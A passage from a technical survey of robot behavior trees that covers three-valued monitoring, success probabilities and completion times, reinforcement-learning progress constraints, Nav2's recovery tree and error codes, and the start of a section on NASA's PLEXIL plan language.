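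*Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same sequence formula, with only 0 and 1 as truth values. Given a recording that violates a tree, its program looks for the smallest change that would make the recording satisfy the tree. For a drone landing of 1,014 steps, solving the whole problem at once took over 2,000 seconds, while repairing the recording piece by piece took less than 30. Dividing up the problem may therefore help planners more than a different set of truth values would.

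The third value is more useful while a robot is carrying out a plan, because the robot has to determine whether "reach A within 10 steps" has failed or still has time left.

However, "unknown" is harder to interpret when it also covers doubtful measurements. Suppose the robot stops on the edge of A at step 6, within the threshold δ, and stays there. At step 10 the largest value is 0, so "reach A within 10 steps" is still unknown, and no later measurement can change that. Since this logic equates "unknown" with Running, the task would keep running forever after its deadline. When the result was "unknown" at step 4, the robot was right to keep driving, but at step 10 it should move further into A or treat the task as late.

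Other monitors distinguish the two cases. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) uses one verdict for statements that are undecided so far and another for those the monitor can never judge because it can't see the necessary data. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024) separates provisional verdicts, such as "possibly true", from a final "inconclusive" that no later observation can change. Given such a final verdict, the robot on the edge of A could stop waiting.

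### Order-free logic in an ordered tree

Kleene's "and" ignores order, so the order in the sequence formula has to come from the cut, which makes Q count only after P's part of the time has ended. This works for a finished plan but can go wrong during a run.

Suppose the delivery robot has to reach a door within 10 steps, and the door must then be open. At step 4 the robot is still on its way and the door is closed. A behavior tree returns Running, because it hasn't yet ticked the condition "door open". In the formula, "reach the door" is unknown and "door open" is false wherever the trace is cut, so the sequence is false. If the robot arrives at step 6 and the door opens at step 7, the sequence becomes true. A monitor using this formula would therefore raise a false alarm at step 4, and its "false" could later change, whereas "false" is final in Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's semantics.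 Changing the condition to "the door opens within 10 steps" would avoid the problem, because its value would also be unknown at step 4.

The selector formula differs more from a ticked tree. It is true if either subtask succeeds, even if the robot never tried the first one. For "go through the door, or take the longer route", a planner may send the robot along the longer route from the start. That is reasonable if the longer route takes less effort, but a monitor using the formula wouldn't detect that a robot did not try a working door.

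Matheu, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *BT2Automata*, avoid both problems by using Kleene's logic only inside the leaves. They represent the tree as an automaton, a kind of state machine, that records which child is running, so it works like a tree with memory. The closed door therefore has no effect until the robot arrives. They used such an automaton to train a simulated robot arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and move it to a target, and the arm succeeded in all 100 test trials.

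A stateless sequence that checks for people on every tick needs a different description. The check can be written as an "always" condition that applies to the whole run. The 2026 planning experiments handle obstacles this way.

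## Success probability and completion time in behavior trees

A monitor can detect that a deadline has passed, but a programmer may also want to know, before the robot starts, how likely a task is to succeed and how long it will take. In 2014, researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published two ways to calculate this from the parts of a behavior tree, one that gives guarantees and one that gives probabilities.

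### Guaranteed success

*How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2014) describes a tree as two functions of the state *x*, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The controller *f* determines the next state, *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ). The status function *r* assigns Running, Success or Failure to each state, which divides the states into three regions, R, S and F. For "open the door", S could contain every state in which the door is fully open, F every state in which the door's motor has jammed, and R all the others.

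A whole tree has the same form as a single action, so two trees can be combined by a simple rule:

```
Sequence(1, 2):  in region S1 use tree 2, elsewhere use tree 1
Fallback(1, 2):  in region F1 use tree 2, elsewhere use tree 1
```

"Use" applies to both the controller and the status. Only the current state matters, so these are the stateless versions of the two nodes.

A tree is finite-time successful from a set of starting states R′ if it always reaches S within some time limit τ and stays inside R′ until it does. A larger R′ means the tree can handle more situations.

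A fallback can enlarge this set. Suppose tree 2 always ends in a state from which tree 1 is guaranteed to succeed (S2 lies inside R1′). The fallback then succeeds from any state in R1′ or R2′, within τ1 + τ2. The textbook by Colledanchise and Ögren gives the example of a humanoid robot that is at most half a metre from home, with these three tasks in a fallback:

| Task | Head height at which it runs | Movement | Time limit |
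|---|---|---|---|
| Walk home | 0.48 m or more | 0.1 m/s towards home | 5 s |
| Stand up | 0.30 to 0.48 m | head rises 0.05 m/s | 4 s |
| Sit up | below 0.30 m | head rises 0.03 m/s | 10 s |

The book gives 10 seconds for the walk, but half a metre at that speed takes 5 seconds. "Walk home" alone works only if the robot is already standing, whereas the fallback works from any posture and takes at most 19 seconds. As in de Souza's coffee example, the task nearest the goal is listed first and runs last.

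In a sequence, every state that counts as success for tree 1 must be one where tree 2 has already finished or is guaranteed to finish. Tree 2 must also stay within those states while it runs. If "open the door" takes at most τ1 and "drive through" at most τ2, the sequence takes at most τ1 + τ2, provided the robot can't knock the door shut on its way through. Colledanchise and Ögren note that the condition for sequences is often harder to meet than the one for fallbacks.

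A sequence can also protect a robot from a badly written controller. In one example, a drone's tree puts "keep altitude above 1,000 feet" before the mission. This order protects the drone from any mistake in the mission controller, provided that the controller can't move the drone through the whole safety margin in a single tick. The drone may still oscillate around the boundary as the mission controller pushes it down and the altitude controller pushes it back up.

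These guarantees assume that the current state fully determines the next one. Colledanchise and Ögren use "robustness" to mean a large set of starting states, and they do not analyze disturbances. A gripper that picks up a box four times out of five from what looks like the same position has no guaranteed maximum completion time.

### Two ways to grasp a box

*Performance Analysis of Stochastic Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise, Marzinotto and Ögren, 2014) replaces the guarantee for such actions with probabilities. Each action in a stochastic behavior tree has a known chance of success and random completion times with known averages. Once an action has succeeded or failed, its status must stay the same until its parent node has finished.

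Suppose a robot tries to pick up a box with one hand and, if that fails, with both. The one-handed grasp succeeds with probability 0.8 and the two-handed grasp with probability 0.6, and they take 4 and 10 seconds on average, respectively. Both durations follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common and a few are very long. For each grasp, failed attempts take as long on average as successful ones.

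The fallback becomes a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. Each state lists the result of every child so far, with 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for no result yet:

```
[ 0, 0] -> [ 1, 0]  one hand succeeds          0.8
[ 0, 0] -> [-1, 0]  one hand fails             0.2
[-1, 0] -> [-1, 1]  both hands succeed         0.6
[-1, 0] -> [-1,-1]  both hands fail            0.4
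```

The chain ends in success through either [1, 0] or [−1, 1], which gives these results:

```
eventual success:    0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6              = 0.92
expected duration:   4 s + 0.2 × 10 s             = 6 s
success within 5 s:  0.8 × 0.713 + 0.12 × 0.180   = 0.59
```

In the last line, 0.713 is the chance that the one-handed attempt ends within 5 seconds (1 − e^(−5/4)), and 0.180 is the chance that both attempts together do. The robot will pick up the box in 92% of cases, but in only 59% if a conveyor belt carries the box out of reach after 5 seconds.

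Changing the order of the grasps, or the way their durations vary, leaves the eventual success rate at 92% but changes the chance of success in time:

| Version | Expected duration | Within 5 s | Within 10 s | Within 20 s | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hand first | 6 s | 59% | 79% | 89% | 92% |
| Both hands first | 11.6 s | 29% | 52% | 77% | 92% |
| One hand first, durations always exactly 4 s and 10 s | 6 s | 80% | 80% | 92% | 92% |

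Colledanchise and colleagues found the same effect of order in a larger example, in which a robot searches the floor, the drawers and a closet for an object and then grasps it. The search succeeds 30% of the time on the floor, 80% in the drawers and 20% in the closet. After 100 seconds, the probability that the whole task had succeeded was about 30% if the robot started with the drawers and about 20% if it started with the floor, although the eventual probability of success was the same.

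In about 80,000 simulated runs of the tree, the average completion times were within 0.18% of the calculated ones. This shows that the calculation is correct under its assumptions, but not whether real grasps behave this way, because the simulation drew action durations from the same exponential distributions as the calculation.

The larger calculation is also approximate. The method computes a subtree's average time to succeed, then treats that time as exponentially distributed in the parent's calculation, although the sum of two exponentially distributed times does not follow an exponential distribution. In the grasping example, successful runs take 5.3 seconds on average. From this average and the 92% success probability alone, the parent's calculation would give a 56% chance of success within 5 seconds, slightly below the true 59%.

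Exponential durations are also a poor basis for choosing a timeout. A real gripper that normally takes 4 seconds is probably stuck if it is still running after 20. But exponential durations are memoryless, so if the one-handed grasp is still running after 20 seconds, its expected remaining time in the model is still 4 seconds and its probability of success is still 0.8. Under the model, the robot therefore has no reason to switch to the slower and less reliable two-handed grasp, however long it has waited.

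The textbook by Colledanchise and Ögren adds actions with fixed durations, which can differ between success and failure. In one example, opening a door takes 10 seconds when it works, but 30% of attempts fail after 5 seconds, when the robot tries to grip the handle. If the action is still running after 6 seconds, its chance of success has risen from 70% to 100%, but its status is still Running.

*Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (2021) uses stochastic behavior trees on a mobile robot that looks for people. Most trees, however, contain no probabilities. According to *Bridging Probabilistic Inference and Behavior Trees* (2025), most extensions learn offline or do probabilistic reasoning in a separate layer, while the tree itself remains largely deterministic.

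### Repeated failures, small samples and wrong reports

The 92% figure assumes that a failed one-handed grasp doesn't change the two-handed grasp's chance of success. If the box is slippery, both are likely to fail. If the two-handed grasp works only 30% of the time after a one-handed failure, the eventual success rate drops to 86%.

Repeating the same action makes this worse. *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking* (Sanders, Danielczuk and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that picks objects out of a bin with either a suction cup or a two-fingered gripper. The robot chose each grasp from the current depth image alone. Cloth looks smooth in such an image, but a suction cup can't hold it because air leaks through. After a failed attempt the bin looked the same, so the robot tried the same grasp again.

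They tested four ways of remembering failures on 12 difficult objects, with ten full bins for each method. The most successful rule was to try the other gripper near the same spot and, if that also failed, to avoid the spot. It raised picks per hour from 81.4 to 168.3. These figures assume 12 seconds per attempt, so the success rate rose from 27% to 56%. A stateless tree would have the same problem as the original robot.

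Newer learned controllers can change their grip between attempts. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026) trains a robot hand to continue from wherever a failed grasp left the object, and its successful retries sometimes use different contact points. In tests of the hand without an arm, 12% to 15% of successes needed a retry. The chance of success on a retry has to be measured separately from that of the first attempt, because the failed grasp may have left the object easier or harder to reach.

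Actions can also depend on each other. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a logically correct sequence of skills may fail for geometric reasons, and that its chance of success depends on the parameters chosen for each movement. For example, a robot that picks up a cup by the rim may be unable to put it on a low shelf.

Success rates are often uncertain. Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Execution*, had a two-armed robot put toy fruit into a blender, close the lid and press the switches. In ten trials of each action, the robot succeeded 3 times with strawberries, 6 times each with bananas and kiwis, 7 times with the lid and 10 times with the switches. The tree allowed three attempts at each action. If attempts are independent, an action with success rate *p* succeeds within three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³, or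 66% for a strawberry.

The estimated success rate for the whole recipe, which included two strawberries, was about 34%. With six strawberries it would be about 6%. The robot completed the recipe, but without a reported success rate for whole runs, the estimate can't be confirmed. Ten trials also leave a wide margin of error. With 3 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of inserting a strawberry within three attempts could be from 19% to 96%.

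Finally, the robot has to detect whether it succeeded. In the grasping example, suppose the sensor reports one in ten failed grasps as a success. The robot then sometimes stops after a failed one-handed grasp without trying both hands. It reports success in 93.5% of runs, more than before, but holds the box in only 90.8%. A log of reported outcomes would therefore make the faulty sensor look like an improvement.

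The blender robot used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to compare pictures taken before and after each action. Suzuki and colleagues recommend that the model return Failure when the result is uncertain, because a false failure uses up at most the remaining attempts, while a false success might lead the robot to close the lid on an empty blender. They did not measure how often the model was wrong.

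### When one subtask undoes another

Stochastic behavior trees also assume that once an action succeeds, its result lasts. Colledanchise and Ögren acknowledge that multiplying probabilities doesn't account for a robot that picks up an object, drops it halfway and has to pick it up again. This is a particular risk when the controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A controller rewarded only for reaching the destination isn't trained to keep holding the object.

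*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a condition from *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) that guarantees the tree will finish. The programmer puts the controllers in their intended order, such as "move to the item", "grasp", "move to the goal" and "place". Each controller must stop being the active one within a limited time, and control must then pass only to a later controller or to overall success. Dropping the item on the way to the goal violates the condition because the tree has to go back to "grasp".

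A progress constraint forbids actions that would lead to such a step backwards, even if the step comes later. To find these actions, the program learns a value *V* for each state from recorded movements. If *l*(*x*) is positive in permitted states and not in others, the basic rule is:

```
V(x) = min( l(x), max over actions u of V(next state after u) )
```

A state therefore has a positive value only if it is permitted now and at least one action leads to another state with a positive value. Both during and after training, the controller may choose only actions that keep the value from becoming negative.

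Rietz and colleagues first tested this with a simulated point that had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. A slope next to the area made the point lose control and slide in. Without constraints, the goal controller drove the point into the unsafe area, the safety controller drove it back out, and this repeated indefinitely. With constraints, the point learned to avoid the slope as well, and it never entered the unsafe area while learning to reach the goal. Training took about 100,000 steps, compared with about a million for a controller that was penalized for violations instead.

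The second test took place in a simulated warehouse, where a small robot with an arm had to deliver items while avoiding a moving forklift. Each version ran 1,000 times in a layout that was not used in training:

| Training | Constraint in the test | Success | Timeout | Other failure | Runs with a dropped item | Runs too close to the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 78% | 3% | 19% | 54.55% | 37.66% |
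| Ordinary | yes | 44% | 31% | 25% | 0.20% | 34.37% |
| With penalty | no | 83% | 1% | 16% | 13.77% | 43.46% |
| With penalty | yes | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1.10% | 27.27% |
| With constraint | yes | 93% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 19.30% |

The ordinary controllers dropped the item in more than half of the runs but still succeeded in 78%, because the tree detected the loss and sent the robot to pick the item up again. The stateless design made up for much of the bad training but added time. The assumption that a completed grasp stays completed was false in most of these runs.

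Adding the constraint only after training almost eliminated the drops but reduced the success rate to 44%. Rietz and colleagues explain that a controller may have learned to place an item by dropping it from too high. When the constraint forbids this, the controller has no other method and keeps trying until time runs out. Its status remains Running, so the tree has no failure to react to.

Training with the constraint from the start avoided this problem and could also be faster. The "place" controller needed about 13 million training steps instead of 22 million, because the constraint ruled out actions that released the box too early. Learning the constraint for the "move" controller required 5 million recorded steps from the ordinary version, on top of the 100 million for training the controller itself.

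The constraint was less effective against the forklift, whose movements the robot could neither control nor know in advance. Even with the best version, the robot came too close to the forklift in 19.30% of runs. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the data collected during training may not be enough to learn reliable constraints, so the mathematical guarantee holds only as far as the learned values are correct.

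## How the Nav2 robot navigation system handles failure and delay

Nav2 is open-source software that drives mobile robots to a requested position. It runs on ROS 2 and uses a behavior tree to decide when to plan a path, when to drive and what to do if either fails. The tree has a fixed list of recoveries (actions the robot takes because another task has failed) and a limit on how many the robot may use, but it contains no success probabilities.

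Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* explains that separate servers plan paths, follow them and carry out recoveries. The leaves of the tree only send requests to these servers and check for results.

### The default tree

Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* gives the default tree in full. Without the nodes that choose between interchangeable algorithms, it looks like this:

```
Retry up to 6 times
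    Pipeline sequence: navigate
        Once a second
            Retry once
                Fallback
                    Near the goal, with a path that is still good?
                    Compute a path
                If a planner recovery would help: clear the global map
        Retry once
            Follow the path
            If a controller recovery would help: clear the local map
    Sequence: recover
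        Would a controller or planner recovery help?
        Reactive fallback
            New goal?
            Round robin
                Clear both maps
                Spin 1.57 radians
                Wait 5 seconds
                Back up 0.30 m at 0.15 m/s
```

The two maps are costmaps, grids in which each cell stores how undesirable it is to drive there. The planner uses the global map to find a path to the goal. The controller, which turns the path into speed commands, uses the local map of the robot's surroundings.

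Nav2's behavior tree ticks 100 times a second. Planning at that rate would send the planner many useless requests, so a decorator limits planning to once a second. The pipeline sequence keeps ticking the planning branch while the robot drives, whereas an ordinary sequence with memory would plan only once. The robot can therefore change its path when an obstacle appears.

Constant replanning can cause what Isla called dithering. The forum post *Navigation2* gives the example of a robot at the middle of a desk that has to reach the other side. Both routes are equally good, so each new plan may reverse the robot's direction. Close to the goal, small errors in the robot's estimated position can also send it on pointless loops. The default tree therefore keeps the old path if the goal is unchanged, the robot is within 4 metres of the goal and the rest of the path is still clear.

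Each retry node has two children, a task and a recovery. According to Nav2's *recovery_node.cpp*, the node ticks the recovery only after the task fails, and tries the task again if the recovery succeeds, so six retries allow up to seven attempts. If the recovery fails, the node returns Failure at once, even if retries remain.

### A blocked corridor, attempt by attempt

Suppose the delivery robot is 20 metres from its goal when someone parks a trolley across the corridor, blocking the only route. To keep the timing simple, assume that the planner takes 0.1 seconds to return a result, that the robot turns at 1 radian per second, and that clearing a map takes no time.

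When the next planning request is due, the robot is too far from the goal to keep its old path, so the tree requests a new one. The planning leaf returns Running for about ten ticks and then Failure, because the planner has found no path. On the same tick, the inner retry node runs its recovery, which clears the global map. Clearing the map helps when an obstacle on it is false. Nav2's *Humble to Iron*, a guide to the changes between two releases, notes that sensor noise can put false obstacles on a costmap. The trolley is real, so the sensors put it back on the map and the second request fails too. The inner node has now used its only retry, so it returns Failure. The robot stops following its old path, and the outer retry node starts the recovery branch.

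That branch contains four actions, and the round-robin node runs them in turn. After each action that succeeds, the robot tries to navigate again:

| Attempt | Starts at | Recovery after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | clear both maps |
| 2 | 0.2 s | spin 1.57 radians (1.6 s) |
| 3 | 2.0 s | wait (5 s) |
| 4 | 7.2 s | back up 0.30 m (2 s) |
| 5 | 9.4 s | clear both maps |
| 6 | 9.6 s | spin 1.57 radians (1.6 s) |
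| 7 | 11.3 s | none, and navigation fails at 11.5 s |

The spin is a quarter turn, and the robot does not drive between spinning and backing up, so it backs 30 centimetres towards a side wall rather than away from the trolley. If the wall is too close and the action fails, the round-robin node moves on to the next action without using up a retry. The task ends early only if all four actions fail in a row.

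The tree does no planning during the 5-second wait, which lasts about 500 ticks. If the owner moves the trolley after 3 seconds, the robot still waits until 7.2 seconds have passed.

Nav2's *Navigate Through Poses*, which describes a similar tree for trips with several stops, explains that six retries give temporary problems, such as a crowd of people or a brief sensor failure, time to pass. In the trolley example, the robot gives up in less than 12 seconds. A robot with a wheel caught on the edge of a carpet would take much longer to give up. Its planner finds a path every time, but path following fails after the robot has made no progress for a set period. If that period is 10 seconds, and the robot tries to follow the path twice in each of the seven attempts, it gives up after about two and a half minutes. This is about 13 times as long as in the trolley example, with the same retry limit,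 because the check that detects the problem is slower.

The limit also applies to the whole trip. The code resets the count only when the retry node finishes or its parent halts it, so getting past an obstacle doesn't restore the retries. A robot on a long trip could meet six obstacles, get past each with a single recovery, and then give up at the seventh as soon as the local retry fails.

### A new goal during a recovery

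The reactive fallback in the recovery branch checks for a new goal on every tick before it continues the current action. If a dispatcher sends a new destination 2 seconds into the 5-second wait, the "new goal?" condition returns Success on the next tick, about 10 milliseconds later. The fallback then halts the wait and returns Success. The outer node ticks the navigation branch, which plans a path to the new destination. Without this condition, the robot would wait the remaining 3 seconds first.

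Nav2's developers recommend the same pattern for other interruptions. For example, a programmer could put the whole tree under a reactive fallback that first checks the battery, so that the robot stops navigating and drives to its charger when the battery is low.

The retry node receives Success both when a recovery works and when a new goal makes the recovery unnecessary, and it adds one to its retry count in either case. A goal that arrives during the sixth recovery therefore gets only one attempt, although the robot has not yet failed to reach it.

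### From bare failure to error codes

In the Humble release, the planning leaf returned the same Failure whether a trolley blocked the corridor, the robot had lost its position or the planner had run out of time. Since the Iron release, the servers have attached a numeric error code to each failure, and the leaf writes that code to the tree's blackboard. Nav2's codes for the planner include "no valid path", "timeout", "start occupied", "goal outside map" and "TF error". TF is the ROS library that converts positions between coordinate frames, such as the robot's and the map's.

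The status is still Failure, but the tree can now also read the outcome through two conditions. "Would a planner recovery help?" returns Success for "no valid path", "timeout" and "unknown". (The guide lists "no valid control" instead of "no valid path", evidently by mistake, since "no valid control" is a controller error and Nav2's similar condition *WouldARouteRecoveryHelp* accepts "no valid route".) "Would a controller recovery help?" returns Success if the controller found no valid command, exceeded its patience limit, made no progress or failed for an unknown reason. Both conditions accept "unknown", the error code for an unidentified fault, so the default tree tries its recoveries even without a diagnosis.

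| What went wrong | Error code | What the default tree does | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trolley blocks the corridor | no valid path | clears maps, spins, waits, backs up | waiting longer |
| The robot's position is unavailable | TF error | ends the task at once | restarting localization |
| The planner ran out of time | timeout | clears maps, spins, waits, backs up | another planner, or more time |

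With a TF error, both conditions return Failure, so the recovery branch stops at its first step and the outer node fails without using any of its six retries. This is sensible, because clearing its maps doesn't help a robot that has no position estimate. But the default tree has no step to restore the estimate. ROS's *nav2_behavior_tree* lists a condition that checks whether a coordinate conversion is available and an action that restarts the search for the robot's position, but programmers have to add these to the tree themselves.

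A wrong position estimate is harder to detect than a missing one. If the estimate puts the robot inside a wall, the conversion still works, and the planner may report "start occupied". Neither condition lists this code, so the task ends. A false obstacle under the robot would produce the same code and also end the task, although clearing the map might have solved that problem.

When planning times out, the behavior tree sends the next request to the same planner with the same time limit, so the default recoveries help only if they make the search easier. Nav2's guide suggests trying another algorithm as an additional recovery.

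Programs that send a robot on a trip also need to know why the trip failed. In the 2024 forum thread *Error codes in NavigateToPose/NavigateThroughPoses*, a user whose software chooses its next step after a failed trip asked for error codes on the navigation request itself. A developer replied that a number like 503 would make every application depend on knowledge of Nav2's internal structure, and asked how much detail people could act on. The user only needed to know whether the planner had found no path or the controller was stuck. Another participant wanted to separate "no path" from "no path, but much of the map is unexplored", because a robot could explore in the second case.

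It is also unclear which failure to report when several things have failed. One participant described a soccer robot that looks for a ball, turns left if it sees none, and then kicks. If the robot can't turn, the search and the turn have both failed, but only the failed turn explains the problem. If the robot turns, finds the ball and misses the kick, the earlier failed search no longer matters.

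Nav2 describes a simpler rule, in which the navigator returns the lowest error code on the blackboard. The codes rise from the lower levels of the software to the higher ones, so a controller error in the 100s takes priority over a planner error in the 200s. This works well if low-level faults cause high-level ones, but the codes don't show which failure came first.

Macenski, in *[Nav2] Support for Error Codes and (New) Error Messages!*, announced in March 2025 that Nav2 would also pass on readable messages with its error codes, so that operators could find the cause of a fault. *Feel like TurtleBot4_Navigation is a "House of Cards" for my robot* illustrates the need for such messages. In it, a user complained of seeing "spin failed" although the robot had never turned, which could have meant either that a nearby obstacle prevented the turn or that the request never reached the server.

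### Time limits and missing replies

Most of Nav2's time limits apply to one component each. The planner has a limit on how long it may search, and the controller on how long it may go without finding a valid command. The progress checker, which ROS's *nav2_controller* describes as a replaceable part of the controller server, ends path following if the robot has not moved a required distance within an allowed time. The simple version counts only distance, so a robot that turns slowly on the spot can look stuck. Nav2's Iron release added a version that also counts rotation as progress.

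The default tree has no time limit for the whole trip. If the progress checker requires half a metre every 10 seconds, a robot could take nearly 7 minutes to cover 20 metres without triggering a failure. The node library includes a timer condition for programmers who need a deadline, but the default tree doesn't use it. Unlike a stochastic behavior tree, the default tree also doesn't calculate an expected time to success.

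The tree communicates with its servers through ROS 2 actions, a standard protocol for long tasks. A task is *accepted* when the server accepts the request and *executing* once work begins. It ends as *succeeded*, as *aborted* if the server stops without completing it, or as *canceled* if the requesting program withdraws it, after passing through *canceling*. Nav2's leaves reduce these states to Success if the server reports the task complete, Running while it is in progress, and Failure otherwise.

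Accepted and executing tasks both show as Running to a parent node, so it can't distinguish a robot that is backing up from one that hasn't started. The canceling state matters when a new goal interrupts a recovery. The reactive fallback halts the leaf, and the leaf sends the server a cancel request. The server takes a moment to stop the motors, and by then the tree has already moved on to the new goal.

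None of the six states describes a server that has not replied. The request may have been lost, the server may be busy, or its acceptance may still be on the way. ROS's documentation of the program that runs the tree lists a default server timeout for such cases. If the timeout is 20 milliseconds, the leaf returns Running for about two ticks and then Failure.

That Failure means only that no reply arrived in time. For a planning request, this hardly matters, because the worst result is an unused path. A late acceptance of "back up 0.30 m" is more serious, because the robot might start reversing after the tree has moved on to another recovery. Without a reply, there is also no error code, so the waiting program has to supply one. Language-model agents have the same problem when a remote tool doesn't answer.

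### Idle and skipped

BehaviorTree.CPP, the library underneath Nav2, has two statuses besides Success, Failure and Running. *Idle* marks a node that has not started or that its parent has reset, and a node must never return it when ticked. If a child node does, Nav2's retry node raises a programming error. In the *k*-BTs of Biggar and colleagues, by contrast, an unhandled value counts as running.

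*Skipped* means that a node did not run because a precondition ruled it out. ROS's source listing shows that a retry node in version 3 of the library handled only the three ordinary answers. Nav2 adopted version 4.5 with its Jazzy release, according to its *Migration Guides*. Nav2's own retry node now returns Skipped if the main task is skipped. If the recovery is skipped, it returns Failure, on the assumption that no recovery is possible.

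The second rule loses information. Suppose a programmer makes "back up" the only recovery for a task, with the precondition that the area behind the robot is clear. If the precondition fails, the parent receives the same Failure as if the robot had tried to back up and hit something. For trips with several stops, newer versions of Nav2's tree keep a separate record of whether each waypoint is pending, completed, skipped or failed.

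### When a plain tree is enough

Nav2's developers added error codes, timers and new kinds of node because the statuses success, failure and running did not cover what their users needed. In *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) examined how far behavior trees in general have the same limitation. They analyzed 31 studies of trees that adapt to change, collected questionnaires from 46 researchers and practitioners in July 2026, and interviewed six specialists. For each of the five groups of problems in the questionnaire (a robot's knowledge, its sensors and motors, its computing system, its mission and its environment), only 4% to 15% of respondents considered a plain behavior tree sufficient.

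One limitation found in the literature is partial observability, where the robot can't see everything it needs to know. A small example in Nav2 is the ROS service *IsPathValid*, which checks whether a path is still free. It returns true or false, and by default it does not count unknown space as an obstacle. A path through a part of the map that no sensor has covered can therefore be "valid". This default lets a robot drive into unexplored areas, which it often has to do.

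Another limitation is that a tree may show where a task failed but not why. This was the complaint in the Nav2 forum, and error codes partly address it. However, the review by Rostamnia and colleagues offers little evidence for either limitation, citing two studies for partial observability and one for unexplained failures.

Respondents saw the least role for trees in dealing with faulty sensors and motors, where 78.6% chose software outside the tree, alone or together with changes to the tree. An interviewee explained that the tree has to detect an abnormal state and act on it, but is not responsible for compensating for it. Nav2 divides the work this way when a robot loses its position. The tree can request a new search for the position, but the localization software does the searching.

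The survey probably makes plain behavior trees look worse than they are. The literature search was for papers on adaptation or evolution, which usually start from something a plain tree can't do. Some of the people invited to the survey had written such papers. About a quarter of the respondents had little experience with behavior trees, and the questionnaire measured opinions, not how often robots failed.

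Whether Nav2's default tree shows the limits of plain behavior trees also depends on what counts as plain. One interviewee argued that a programmer can build nearly everything from sequences, fallbacks and parallel nodes, and that the newer node types are mostly shorthand. On that view, Nav2's default tree is a plain behavior tree. If its retry counters and error codes count as extensions, the same tree is evidence that plain behavior trees are insufficient.

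Rostamnia and colleagues conclude that plain trees are adequate when the tasks are known, the conditions are explicit and the programmer can specify the recoveries in advance. The interviewees thought trees were especially good at reacting when a person or another machine gets in the way, though one added that "you can react [only] if you have a branch for it". Factories often meet these requirements. Safety certification discourages changing a robot's software while the robot is running, so operators usually stop and restart the robot for a major change. The tree therefore only has to coordinate recoveries that engineers have already approved.

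## PLEXIL, NASA's language for plans with unknown outcomes

The operators of a Mars rover can't step in quickly when something goes wrong, because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. The simplest spacecraft software runs a list of commands at fixed times. If the list schedules a drive to end at noon and a picture at noon, the camera takes the picture whether or not the rover has arrived. Engineers can leave a long gap between the drive and the picture, but then the rover stands idle whenever the drive goes well.

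An executive is an onboard program that carries out a plan and uses current readings to decide when to start, stop or skip each step. In *JWST*, Dashevsky and Balzano describe such a design for the James Webb Space Telescope. After a failure, the telescope continues with the unaffected parts of its observation plan. The Perseverance rover on Mars also has an onboard planner. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) say it reduces wasted time and energy by making scheduling decisions on the spot.

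Researchers at NASA and Carnegie Mellon University designed PLEXIL, the Plan Execution Interchange Language, so that people and various planning programs could write plans for the same executive to run. *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)* (Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a rover that drives until its target comes into view or time runs out. The rover then uses its panoramic camera if it can see the target and its navigation camera if it can't. Throughout the plan, whenever the temperature falls below 0 °C, the rover heats itself to 10 °C.

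### States and outcomes

A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes. Most leaves send a command or assign a value to a variable, and the inner nodes, called lists, group other nodes. Once a list starts, all its children wait at the same time, and each starts when its own conditions are met. In a behavior tree, by contrast, a tick visits the children in order. To take a picture after a drive, the programmer gives the picture node the start condition "the drive node has finished". PLEXIL also offers ready-made sequences and loops, which a translator turns into such conditions.

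A node is always in one of seven states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inactive | the parent has not started |
| Waiting | the node is waiting for its start condition |
| Executing | the task is under way |
| Finishing | the node is waiting for its last actions to end |
| Failing | the node is stopping after a failure or interruption |
| Iteration_Ended | one run is over, and the node may repeat |
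| Finished | the node will not run again unless a node above it repeats |

The outcome is a separate value that starts as Unknown and later becomes Success, Failure, Interrupted (the node stopped early, as the plan specified) or Skipped (the node never ran). After a failure or interruption, a failure type records the reason, such as "precondition failed" or "parent failed".

In PLEXIL, an Unknown outcome means only that the node has no result yet. The language has no outcome for a drive that has ended but may or may not have reached its goal.

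Estlin and colleagues separated state from outcome because later steps should often go ahead even if an earlier one failed. In their Mars plan, the rover turns towards its second location once it has finished a measurement at the first or the drive there has failed. A ROS 2 action, by contrast, uses a single value for both progress and result.

### The eight conditions

Up to eight conditions control how a node moves between these states. Each is true, false or unknown:

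| Condition | If true | If false | If unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | check the precondition | keep waiting | keep waiting |
| Skip | skip the node | no effect | no effect |
| Pre | start the task | Failure | Failure or start, depending on the description |
| Invariant | continue | abort, Failure | continue |
| Exit | abort, Interrupted | continue | continue |
| End | check the postcondition | continue | continue |
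| Post | Success | Failure | Failure in the formal semantics |
| Repeat | run again | Finished | wait in Iteration_Ended |

The main sources for these rules are PLEXIL's user guide (2021) and two versions of a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every plan does. *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL* (Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu, 2007) gives the earlier version, and *Rewriting Logic Semantics of a Plan Execution Language* (Dowek, Muñoz and Rocha, 2010) gives the later one.

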